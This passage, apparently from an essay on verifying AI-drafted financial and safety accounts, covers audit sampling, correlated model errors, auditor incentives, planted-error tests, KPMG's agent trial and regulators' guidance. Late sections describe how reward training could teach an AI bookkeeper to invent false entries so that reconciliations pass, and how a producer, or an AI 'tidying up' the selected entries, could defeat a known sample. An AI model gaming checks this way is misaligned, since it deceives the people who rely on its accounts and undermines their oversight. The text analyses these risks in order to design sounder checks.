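| Data | Results of individual runs are public; most of the tasks are private, so that models can't train on them | The overall shares are public; the work that the models rated is internal |
| Code | The code that fits the curve is public | Code would help little without the rated work, the rating instructions and the same model |
| Logs | Some transcripts of models at work are public | Records of staff and Claude at work are internal |
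| What an outsider can do | Refit the curve, change its assumptions and compare the results | Compare the published shares with each other |

An outsider can thus repeat METR's calculation of time horizons from task results, and can test a correction like the one in March without asking METR for anything. The outsider can't easily check whether the human times are right or whether the tasks resemble real work. Refitting the curve also can't make up for a shortage of long tasks. METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

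The ratings are the difficult part of Anthropic's index to check. Suppose the models rated 1,000 equally weighted pieces of work and classified 260 as led by Claude. Anyone can confirm that this is 26%. But if an independent reader agreed with only four in five of those 260 ratings and with all of the other 740, the share would be 20.8%. To check the ratings, the reader would need to see the work itself, which contains trade secrets. An outsider could see it only if Anthropic agreed or an audit law gave them access.

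The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from rating errors alone, though its size is less certain. If a newer model rated the August work, it might have applied "leads" differently from the model that rated the February work. Anthropic could test this by having one model rate both months again, and it could publish how often staff agree with that model's ratings of the same work.

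## Deciding how much to check

Even a checker with access to every record rarely has time to go through them all. A program can recompute the warranty provision in less than a second, and a workbook with 20,000 formulas in not much longer, but tracing figures back to the records is far slower. If matching a sale to its delivery note takes ten minutes, tracing all 12,000 machines would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

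It therefore makes sense to have a program recompute every step and to keep people's time for tracing and judgement. A program can also find some failures that aren't arithmetical. Poeltl and colleagues attributed 15% of wrong answers to delivery and technical failures, such as blank answer cells and formulas that show an error message after recalculation. Other mistakes need a human reader, such as when one agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46. A checker would notice that only by comparing the model with the loan's terms.

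Many audits once covered every transaction, until the rapid growth of companies in the early twentieth century made that impractical, according to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, treats sampling as a trade-off between the cost of examining everything and the harm from a wrong conclusion. If the harm is too great to accept any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything.

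In the warranty record, the failure rate and the repair cost each affect the whole provision, so a checker should examine both. The 12,000 sales are better suited to sampling, because each one changes the provision by only £1.20.

### Materiality

The sample size depends on how large an error must be to matter. Suppose a company's customers owe it £10 million, and an £800,000 error anywhere in the accounts would change a bank's decision. The checker can't allow the full £800,000 in customers' debts, because the stock figure may be wrong too. Auditors therefore set a lower limit for each part of the accounts, which the PCAOB calls tolerable misstatement. Here the limit for customers' debts might be £500,000.

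Suppose 10,000 customers owe £1,000 each and the limit on error is £500,000. That is the debt of 500 customers, or 5% of the list, so the checker needs a sample that would probably reveal a problem if 5% of the customers were fictitious. If the limit were £200,000, the sample would need to be larger, because it would have to reveal a problem when only 2% were fictitious.

### The size of a random sample

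If a share p of the items is wrong, an item drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n drawn items are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n, and the checker then misses every error. With 2% of items wrong and 149 draws, this probability is 0.98^149, or about 4.9%, so the checker has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one error.

A checker can overlook errors in the sample. If they notice only half of them, the chance of finding none is (1 − p/2)^n, where p is the error rate and n is the sample size. The sample then has to be about twice as large to give the same chance of finding at least one error.

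| Share of items wrong | Sample if the checker notices every error | Sample if the checker notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

Dividing 3 by the share of items that are wrong gives roughly how many randomly chosen items to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 2% are wrong, that is 150 items. The size of the list hardly matters. With the same 2% wrong, a list of 10 million items needs 149 checks and a list of 1,000 needs about 138.

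The calculation for errors that the checker notices half the time assumes that the misses happen by chance. If the checker can't recognise a forged delivery note at all, no sample is large enough to catch it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a material error.

A clean sample of 149 supports the conclusion that fewer than 2% of the items are wrong, but not that none are. If one item in 10,000 is wrong, 149 random draws will include it about 1.5% of the time, however large the error is. The PCAOB's remedy is to individually examine every item in which an error could by itself exceed the tolerable amount, and to sample the rest.

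If the sample contains errors, the checker has to project them onto the whole list. Suppose 3 of the 149 sampled customers do not exist. That is 2% of the sample, which projects to about £200,000 of the £10 million. But a sample this small could easily have included too few of the fictitious customers. At 95% confidence, the true figure could be as high as about £510,000, which is above £500,000, so the checker needs to do more work before accepting the balance.

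Checking a small sample is not enough for many safety accounts, because a few errors can change the conclusion. The chemical plant's log shows 2 valve failures in 5,000 tests, and the limit is a failure rate of 0.001. If three of the 4,998 recorded successes were really failures, the rate would reach the limit. A checker would have to examine about 3,160 entries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those three, so it makes sense to check the whole log.

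### Monetary-unit sampling

Customers rarely all owe the same amount, and a fictitious debt of £400,000 matters more than one of £400. Monetary-unit sampling allows for this by drawing pounds instead of customers. Each pound has the same chance of selection, and the checker examines the whole balance that contains it. For £10 million of balances and a tolerable error of £500,000, the AICPA method works like this:

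1. Divide the tolerable error by a factor that depends on the risk the checker will accept. For 95% confidence with no errors expected, the factor is 3.0, which gives an interval of £166,667.
2. Choose a random starting point within the first interval, such as the 70,000th pound.
3. Add up the balances in order. Select the one that contains the 70,000th pound, then the one that contains the 236,667th, and so on.
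4. Continue to the end of the list. £10 million divided by £166,667 gives 60 selections.

The factor of 3.0 is the 3 in the shortcut above. If £500,000 of the £10 million (5%) is fictitious, the chance that a random sample of 60 pounds includes none of it is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

The sample is certain to include any balance of £166,667 or more and has a one in ten chance of including a balance of £16,667. If the checker expects some error, the sample has to be larger. With £100,000 of expected error, the AICPA's adjustment raises the sample size from 60 to about 88.

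The method is poor at detecting understatement because the chance of selection depends on the recorded amount. If a customer owes £400,000 but the ledger says £1,000, that balance has only a 0.6% chance of being selected. A balance recorded as zero, or missing from the ledger, cannot be selected. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, recommends the method for data with no zero items and few errors, most of them overstatements.

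That makes it a reasonable choice for money owed to a company and a poor one for a warranty provision, where the usual worry is that the figure is too low. Finding missing items still requires tracing from outside evidence into the ledger.

### Long chains of steps

In a chain of calculations, each step uses earlier results, so one wrong step can make the final figure wrong, whereas an error in one customer's balance doesn't affect the other balances. Suppose a financial model has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

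Spot checks don't help much when only one step is wrong. If one of 50 steps is wrong and the checker looks at five chosen at random, the chance of including the wrong one is 10%. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to look at 48. This is the main reason to recompute every step by machine and to read every formula that affects an important figure.

### When the formulas fail

The formulas assume that errors are independent, but errors in AI-generated accounts often are not. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) notes that AI may reduce small slips, such as mistyped figures, but can also create systematic errors that repeat.

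Suppose the 10,000 balances come from 50 files of 200, and the AI system misread the currency in one file. All 200 balances in that file are wrong, which is 2% of the total. A checker who draws 149 balances at random from the full list has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong balance. But a checker who saves time by picking one file at random and examining all 200 balances in it has only a 2% chance, despite checking more balances.

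A chain of steps can also be more reliable than the formula predicts when errors share a cause. If the only risk is a 1% chance of a misunderstanding that would make all 50 steps wrong, the whole chain is right 99% of the time, rather than the 61% the formula gives.

The remedy is to stratify by cause, which means grouping items that could all be wrong for the same reason, such as a shared formula, source file or AI model version, and sampling from each group. Taking three balances from each of the 50 files gives a sample of 150 that is certain to include three from the misread file. When the checker finds an error, the next step is to find its cause and examine everything else that cause could have affected.

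A larger sample doesn't fix a biased method. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* describes an experiment in which 81 senior auditors from the four largest firms learned that management's process for estimating revenue left things out and so tended to overstate revenue. A third of them thought a larger sample would be enough to fix the problem.

Letting an AI system choose the suspicious items has a similar limit, because the system may miss whole types of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases met the error target in 17 jurisdictions, while adding ordinary review of other cases met it in 25. When the AI flagged every detectable error, reviewing only flagged cases met the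 target in 21 jurisdictions, and adding ordinary review met it in 27. It therefore seems wise to also check a random sample of the items the AI doesn't flag.

#### A producer who knows the sample

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 customers are fictitious and the producer learns which 149 the checker has selected. About three of those 149 will be fictitious. The producer can forge documents for those three, or delete them from the ledger, and leave the other 197 alone. The checker then finds nothing wrong and wrongly concludes, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 200 customers are fictitious.

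A dishonest producer benefits just as much from controlling the random draw. About one random sample in 20 would miss all 200 fictitious customers, so a producer who can choose the random seed needs to try only about 20 seeds to find a sample that contains none of them.

The order of work can prevent most of this:

1. The producer hands over the complete record, and the checker keeps a copy or a hash of it.
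2. The checker then draws the sample, using a number that the producer could neither choose nor predict, such as the result of a dice roll.
3. The checker compares each selected entry with the saved record, and counts any later correction as an error.
4. The checker gets the evidence from outside parties where possible, and doesn't replace a selected item just because its documents are missing.

When documents are missing, the PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether their conclusion would change if the unexamined items were wrong. If it would, they should consider other ways to get the evidence. They also have to consider whether the reason the documents are missing casts doubt on management's integrity.

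This procedure can't stop a producer from forging documents for all 200 customers in advance, but it makes the fraud more work. It is worth following even if nobody has a motive to cheat, because an AI system that sees the list of selected items may tidy up those entries without being asked.

### The time that review takes

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) estimates how long people need to review AI work, using figures from *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on realistic professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to grade a finished one. If review takes as long as grading, it takes 27% of the time needed to do the work by hand. Even if AI produced a perfect draft instantly, reviewing it would limit the work to at most 3.7 times its original speed.

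Tracing figures to invoices is different from grading, so an accountant might need longer. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports that AI agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes on audit tasks that auditors were estimated to need 2 to 12 hours for. These estimates leave out senior review and the correction of mistakes. If review took 27% of an eight-hour task, it would last more than two hours, far longer than the agent's drafting time.

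A McKinsey survey cited in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* found that only 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees reviewed all of its content before use. A similar share said employees checked 20% or less.

### The errors that reviewers miss

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary working paper, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 finance and human-resources managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers who believed an AI tool had written the documents had an average F1 score of 0.48. A manager who found half of the errors and was right about half of the passages they flagged would score 0.5. Managers would probably have done better with more time.

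Telling managers that the author was an "AI employee" rather than a human made no significant difference on average. But among managers whose organisations listed AI agents on their org charts, the "AI employee" label lowered F1 from 0.44 to about 0.37. In the AI-tool group, 98% asked for another review when it was free, but only about 45% did when an unnecessary request would cost them money.

The financial reviewers in He and colleagues' study found 44% of the reasoning errors, so assuming that a checker notices half seems reasonable, if slightly optimistic. If a checker noticed only 44%, the sample needed for a 2% error rate would rise from 299 to 339. Neither study tested how well people trace figures to evidence, which may be easier than spotting errors in a document.

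Showing the steps may help less than hoped. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an AI agent that paused to show each step and its formulas, and another that only summarised its changes. They noticed 2.12 problems per session with the steps and 1.75 without, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small study. They met about half of the task's requirements either way. They explained the agent's work in more detail after seeing the steps, but one participant said that trusting the step-by-step agent more meant feeling less need to be thorough, which is worrying if other people react the same way.

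People may also hardly test the formulas. In *TableTalk* (2025), participants did little testing or debugging of spreadsheets they had built with AI, and evaluators then found formula errors in them.

AI review can be a cheap extra check. In 45 review tasks in *FinancialAuditBench*, all ten models improved the average quality of the audit documents they corrected. Some documents got worse, though, and the models didn't reliably fix every error.

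### When a check is worth its cost

A full check is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss from missing it, exceeds the effort of checking. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer could look up nine figures in company filings at a stated 3 minutes each, or 27 minutes in total. A missed error counted as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking everything was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% (27/600) of the drafts contained an error.

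To decide how much to check, the checker has to know the error rate. When the true rate was 30% and the reviewer's instructions stated it correctly, no wrong figure got through. When the instructions stated 3% instead, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per draft, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo tested only one AI model, with the costs written into its instructions, so people may behave differently.

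The checker should therefore estimate the error rate from its own samples, not from the producer's claims. By the same shortcut as before, the checker must fully check about 67 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. Those drafts must be the same kind as the ones it wants to skip, and it should probably restart the count when the producer changes its AI model.

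## Choosing who checks

Finding no errors in a sample means little if the checker couldn't have recognised them. The coffee-machine company could give its warranty record to an audit firm, an engineer who knows pumps, another company's AI system, or the same AI system in a new session. All of them could confirm that 12,000 × 0.03 × £40 is £14,400, but they would differ a lot in what else they noticed.

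A checker needs to be competent to judge the account, have access to the records behind it, make different errors from the producer, and have no stake in the result. There are usually signs when one of these is missing.

| What the checker needs | Signs that it is missing | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Many comments on arithmetic and layout, few on method | Give the checker an old account with known faults |
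| Access | Conclusions "based on the information provided", or records that the company selected | Ask for a record that the company didn't offer |
| Separate errors | Producer and checker agree, and later evidence contradicts both | Count how often they make the same mistake on the same items |
| No stake | Results bunch just inside a limit | Have someone else repeat a random part of the work |

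Competent checkers may be getting harder to find. Raconteur quotes Akber Datoo, who runs a data consultancy, as saying auditors have a clear skills gap. Reviewing figures that AI has influenced takes some data science, which most auditors haven't learned, and many AI developers know little about accounting standards. Datoo's firm works in this area, so he has a reason to stress the gap. Phil Broadbery, head of technology at the audit firm PKF Littlejohn, has a related worry because junior staff learn their trade partly by gathering and checking evidence, which AI systems now do. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, cut its graduate intake from 1,399 in 2023 to 942 in 2025. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) also lists the loss of human knowledge over time among the risks of using AI in audits.

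Access can conflict with confidentiality. *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026), a staff paper from India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), says that no tool should process or keep client information outside the audit firm's controlled environment. An auditor who follows this can't paste 420 repair notes into a public chatbot. The firm may have to use an older model on its own servers, so the checker with the best access may not be the most competent one.

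### Errors that producer and checker share

Competence and access are fairly easy to assess in advance. It is harder to tell whether two checkers' errors will be independent, because even checkers who have never met can make the same mistakes.

Software engineers learned this in the 1980s. They had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the computer take a majority vote. The plan relied on failures being independent, as did the plant with two cooling pumps. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to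 pass an acceptance test.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the students had made equivalent mistakes. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a different answer when the computer rounds. Students who hadn't copied each other made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

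Language models have much more in common than those students, since their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

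*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found the same trend with a different measure. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and they relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, so the 60% may not apply to ledgers. The trend is more worrying than the number because, if it continues, better models will make fewer errors but another model will be less likely to detect those that remain.

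A checker can score well overall and still miss most of the errors that the producer tends to make. Suppose a company tests an AI checker on 1,000 errors of all kinds, and it misses 100 of them, or 10%. Of the 1,000 errors, 100 are of kinds that the producer tends to make, such as misreading how long a guarantee lasts. The checker misses 60 of those and only 40 of the other 900.

The producer's own accounts contain a different mix of errors. If 80 out of every 100 errors are of the producer's usual kinds, the checker misses 48 of these and about one of the other 20. It therefore misses 49% of all errors, nearly five times the rate in the test. The table compares this checker, A, with a weaker one, B, which misses 20% of errors of every kind.

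| Who checks | Errors missed out of 100 in the producer's accounts |
|---|---|
| A | 49 |
| A, then a second copy of A that misses the same errors | 49 |
| B | 20 |
| A, then B, if their misses are unrelated | 10 |

B is the better choice here, although it did half as well in the general test. A second copy of A adds nothing in this example, so it would be wrong to multiply 10% by 10% and expect 1%. In practice, a second copy would probably catch a few more errors by chance. The company should test any checker on errors the producer has made, which it can collect from past corrections or by running the producer on old periods with known results.

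A person who traces figures to bank statements, or an ordinary program that recomputes formulas, is likely to make different mistakes from a language model. It therefore seems better to pair a model with one of these than with a second model, unless a test shows that the two models fail on different items.

Companies may be most willing to accept an AI checker's figures when they also used AI to produce their own, which is when the two are most likely to share errors. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 115 financial executives valued a patent for an invented company and then saw an auditor's estimate. The researchers told some of them that the company used AI for its own valuations and others that it used human specialists. They also varied whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or an AI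 system. Executives whose company used AI ended up nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI system, a difference of about $1.05 million. The experiment measured trust and did not test whether the estimates were accurate, but when both sides use AI, agreement could mean that both models have made the same mistake.

### Who pays the checker

An auditor whose errors are entirely separate may still report what the client wants. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

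Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measured their air and water pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The auditors' readings for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, bunched just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke that limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, they changed several things:

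- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no plant could withhold payment.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

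Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old incentives, rather than an inability to measure, led to the false reports. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that polluted most.

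The experiment introduced its changes at nearly the same time, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have produced careless auditors instead of dishonest ones. Pollution readings are also easier to check by repetition than warranty estimates. If a second auditor estimates a failure rate of 3.6% instead of 3%, the first may only have judged the evidence differently. Linking auditors' pay to back-checks would therefore suit tracing and measurement better than judgements about assumptions.

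Ordinary company audits are more like Gujarat's old system than its new one, because companies pay their auditors. But they have safeguards that the Gujarat audits lacked: a committee of the board usually appoints the auditor, regulators inspect a selection of audits, which is a kind of back-check, and auditors can lose their licence. Even so, an auditor who finds a £9,600 shortfall in the warranty provision has to raise it with the people who may renew the contract.

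Using AI doesn't remove this pressure. The Wisconsin School of Business says that AI has no motive to be optimistic because it isn't a traditional employee. But people at the audit firm choose the model, write its instructions and decide which of its alarms to follow up, and the firm still wants to keep the client. A supplier could also build the same bias into an AI checker without anyone deciding to, by training it on which reports customers accept.

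### Checkers who approve everything

An impartial checker may still approve accounts without examining them. If 98% of accounts are sound, a checker who approves them all this way will be right 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this incentive to skip the check the verifier's dilemma. VeriLLM is designed to counter it partly by hiding from each machine whether its task is to run the model or to check another machine's run.

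Suppose a checker earns the same fee whether or not she does the work, and a full check takes £600 worth of her time. Two accounts in 100 contain a serious error, and half of these errors are discovered later. If she approves every account without checking it, she is caught on one in 100. The penalty would have to exceed £60,000 each time to make honest work pay better, which is more than many small firms could afford.

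The usual remedy is to plant errors. Airport software similarly adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag to see whether the screener notices. If the person who commissions the check puts an error into one account in ten, a checker who approves everything is caught on about 11 accounts in 100. The penalty then only has to exceed about £5,500.

Planted errors also measure how good an honest checker is. By the same arithmetic as for a clean sample, a checker who finds all of 59 randomly chosen planted errors probably catches at least 95% of similar errors. This doesn't show that the checker will catch other kinds. Swapped digits, for example, are easy to plant and find, so a checker can catch them all and still miss a fault in the method. The planted errors should include the producer's usual mistakes, omissions as well as wrong figures, and some cases where genuine evidence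 doesn't support the entry.

There are a few practical difficulties:

- An AI checker may learn to recognise planted errors by their style, especially if one model writes them all. People should write some, and others should come from real corrections.
- A checker who flags every line will find every planted error. The score therefore has to count false alarms too.
- Somebody has to remove the errors before the account goes out. The person who plants them should work on a copy and keep a list. In a safety document, a forgotten planted error could be dangerous.
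- If the company that issues the account plants the errors, it can tell its checker where they are. An outside party should do it.

An AI checker that approves everything may not be doing so to save effort. The reviewer in Lijo's experiment looked up fewer figures when it was told that errors were rare. Regularly planting errors would give such a reviewer evidence about the error rate and let its users notice if it had stopped checking.

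### KPMG's trial

Audit firms have started to test AI systems as checkers on real audits. According to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, KPMG used more than 100 AI agents in 2026 to audit the accounts of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies on the London stock market. A conventional team also audited the accounts, and KPMG relied only on that team's work when it signed them off.

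KPMG took four months to build the agents, which gathered and analysed data, documented the work and drafted conclusions. They could also suggest next steps to each other. Staff set the agents' goals, told them about the business and earlier audits, reviewed their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. An audit partner then signed off the experimental audit as if it were real.

Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said the agents asked "better questions" than the accountants in some situations and went much deeper in several cases. In one area a person had to step in because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. Burnet said people's involvement had remained critical, and that the system recorded each agent's use of documents down to individual characters, with timestamps. If so, KPMG has the kind of record that would let somebody else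 check the agents' work.

Little of this evidence is public so far. KPMG gave the FRC a high-level overview, declined to tell the Financial Times the exact size of its team, and wouldn't say whether AI audits would lower its fees. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (2026) reports that KPMG didn't answer a request for more details. The press reports don't say how many errors either team found, give a rate of false alarms, or compare the hours worked. The claim that the AI asks "better questions" comes from KPMG, which hopes to sell the system.

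A parallel audit could provide much better evidence than this, because two checkers examine the same account. Suppose the conventional team finds 40 problems and the agents find 50, with 30 in common, so together they find 60. The agents catch 30 of the conventional team's 40 problems, or 75%. If the two teams' misses are independent, the agents should also catch about 75% of all the problems. The total would then be about 67, including about seven that neither team found.

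Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. The estimate is too low if both teams find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones. This could happen here because KPMG's staff gave the agents information from earlier audits, and a wrong idea in those audits could have misled both teams. Planting some errors in a copy of the accounts would help, since KPMG would know how many had been planted.

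KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits. Burnet said that the technology isn't yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, and that few companies have data clean enough for the agents. The need for clean data could bias the next results, because companies that have it probably also have fewer errors. PwC has run several parallel audits too. Most audit departments are well behind. In a Gartner survey cited by ITPro, 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way, but just 30% used it for audit testing or writing audit scripts.

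The chairs of companies' audit committees, who appoint auditors, have mixed views on AI. In a report by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a policy group for large audit firms, 23% of chairs had "limited" confidence in it. Some worried that auditors would rely on it too much and become less sceptical.

### Regulators' positions

The regulators agree that a person answers for the result. "You can't blame it on the box," said Mark Babington of the FRC, in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*. The FRC had just published guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance lets the "human in the loop" of an agentic system set a goal and review the work at certain points, without approving every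 action. KPMG's staff did roughly this. It is efficient, but reviewers can't notice what happens between those points unless the agents' records show it.

*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) describes the FRC's November 2026 guidance for auditors who share their AI tools' findings or let a client use the tools. The guidance identifies four threats to independence: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity.

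Self-review is the most relevant to AI-drafted accounts. If a company adopts an estimate from its auditor's tool, the auditor has to check its own tool's figure the following year. If the company uses the tool directly, the producer and checker will also make the same errors because they are the same system.

The self-interest threat may grow when the technology is new or the client lacks it, because an auditor who shows it off may seem to be advertising for future work. Familiarity becomes a concern if the auditor regularly advises on unrelated topics and starts to look too close to management. Umesh (2026) adds in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the risk is greater when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit.

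The guidance explains existing rules and adds no new ones. Auditors don't have to document a formal assessment for every insight, and they can still report what auditing standards require, such as weak controls. This seems sensible, since an audit is of little use if the auditor keeps quiet about a faulty ledger to stay independent.

NFRA's staff paper of July 2026 tells audit firms to evaluate a tool themselves before relying on a supplier's claims about its accuracy, and to approve it again after a major change such as a model update. It says that firms should examine a tool that chooses and tests samples more closely than a translation aid, and that auditors should periodically test any "low risk" labels a tool assigns. It also warns firms not to let time savings cut into the time for review, which may be difficult when clients expect lower fees.

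The paper is staff guidance and states that it isn't an NFRA policy or standard. In September, NFRA set up a nine-member committee to advise it on AI and other technology risks, according to Business Standard's *NFRA sets up advisory panel on audit quality, AI and technology risks* (2026).

The US PCAOB has amended its evidence standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, effective for audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The amendments deal with how auditors use electronic information, including how they test its reliability. They set no standard for how different an auditor's AI system must be from the client's. Internationally, the IAASB plans guides on quality management before firms deploy technology, oversight during an audit and monitoring afterwards. The full set is due in July or August 2027.

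Accountability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but not a way to know whether a tool works. UKTN's *Audit regulator publishes first ever guidance on AI use* (2025) reports that in 2025 the FRC found "no formal monitoring performed" by the six largest firms of how AI tools affected audit quality. In its paper, NFRA asks firms to monitor their tools, but not to test whether a tool misses the same errors that the client's AI system makes. That test would be useful, and it needs only a set of the client's past errors and a count of how many the tool finds.

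### Outside auditors for AI developers

State legislators in the US have applied the idea of outside audits to AI developers in bills including Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Such a register can help a developer's customers find out who has audited badly before, but it doesn't by itself make auditors competent or independent.

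Who pays the auditor matters as much here as it did in Gujarat. If a law requires an audit but lets the developer choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire the firm, it recreates the system that produced all those readings just below the limit. A state could instead charge developers a levy, assign auditors at random from a list of qualified ones, and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. But there are few large AI developers and probably few people who can audit them. Many of those people have worked for a developer or hope to, so random assignment might still select an auditor with a conflict of interest.

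A law also has to specify what the auditor may see. To check Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads, for example, an auditor would need the rated work, not just a summary of the ratings. The auditor could choose a sample, read it on the company's premises and publish only the findings, which would protect most trade secrets.

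## When checking works without an opponent

An auditor whom a state assigns at random has no reason to please the AI developer or to want its account to fail. An opponent such as a short-seller has a reason to want it to fail, because they make money if the figures turn out to be wrong. Whether an account needs an opponent depends partly on how its errors arise and partly on whether the producer can prove its claims to a single checker.

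### Errors that ignore the checks

Suppose the coffee-machine company splits its 360 expected claims by region and fault so it can send the right spare parts to each region.

| | Pump | Heater | Seal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| South | 70 | 40 | 10 | 120 |
| West | 50 | 20 | 50 | 120 |
| Total | 170 | 90 | 100 | 360 |

If the AI system mistypes West's 50 pump claims as 60, the West row and the pump column no longer add up, and the wrong figure is where they cross. A table with correct totals can still be wrong, but only if at least four figures are wrong and their errors cancel in every row and column, which almost never happens with independent slips.

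If the producer is honest, the check works just as well when everyone knows which totals the checker will add up. The checker can also use past mistakes to estimate how well the check works. If the totals exposed 45 of last year's 50 slips, they should expose about 90% of this year's, because an honest producer doesn't steer errors towards places the totals miss. Random sampling also finds honest errors at the rates worked out earlier, as long as the checker allows for errors that share a cause.

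### Errors shaped by the checks

Now suppose the AI system has lost the regional data but still has the totals. It could write 60 pumps and 20 heaters for North, and 60 pumps and 50 heaters for South. Every total would still be correct, but South would be ten pumps short.

Anyone who needs a wrong table to pass a check of its row and column totals has many to choose from. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many wrong tables satisfy fixed checks like these. The number of figures also grows faster than the number of totals. A 3 by 3 table has nine figures and six totals, while a 100 by 100 table has 10,000 figures and only 200 totals.

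A bank reconciliation has the same weakness. The models in AccountingBench closed gaps by inventing transactions, and training could teach a system to do this. Suppose a developer gives an AI bookkeeper one point for each month in which the ledger agrees with the bank statement, and in some months a £1,200 payment is missing from the ledger. If the system searches for the payment, it finds it and earns the point 70% of the time. If it instead enters a false £1,200 payment for office supplies, the balances agree and it earns the point every time.

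| Rule for awarding points | Average for searching | Average for a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if the balances agree | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The developer also traces one entry in 20, and a false one earns nothing | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| A false entry that the developer finds costs 6 points | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A false entry costs 3 points, and an honestly reported difference earns half a point | 0.85 | 0.80 |

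Training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded more, so the first two rules teach the system to make false entries. The system can learn this without intending to deceive, or even being able to tell false entries from true ones. A company could get the same result without training anything if it tried ten bookkeeping tools and kept the one with the fewest unexplained differences, or if it paid its human bookkeepers a bonus for clean reconciliations.

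The last two rules work only if the developer recognises a false entry when tracing it. If the system can also forge the invoice, a false entry earns a full point again. Adding checks one at a time may therefore only move the errors elsewhere, and the detection rate for last year's mistakes is no longer a guide to the rate for this year's.

### Proofs that need no opponent

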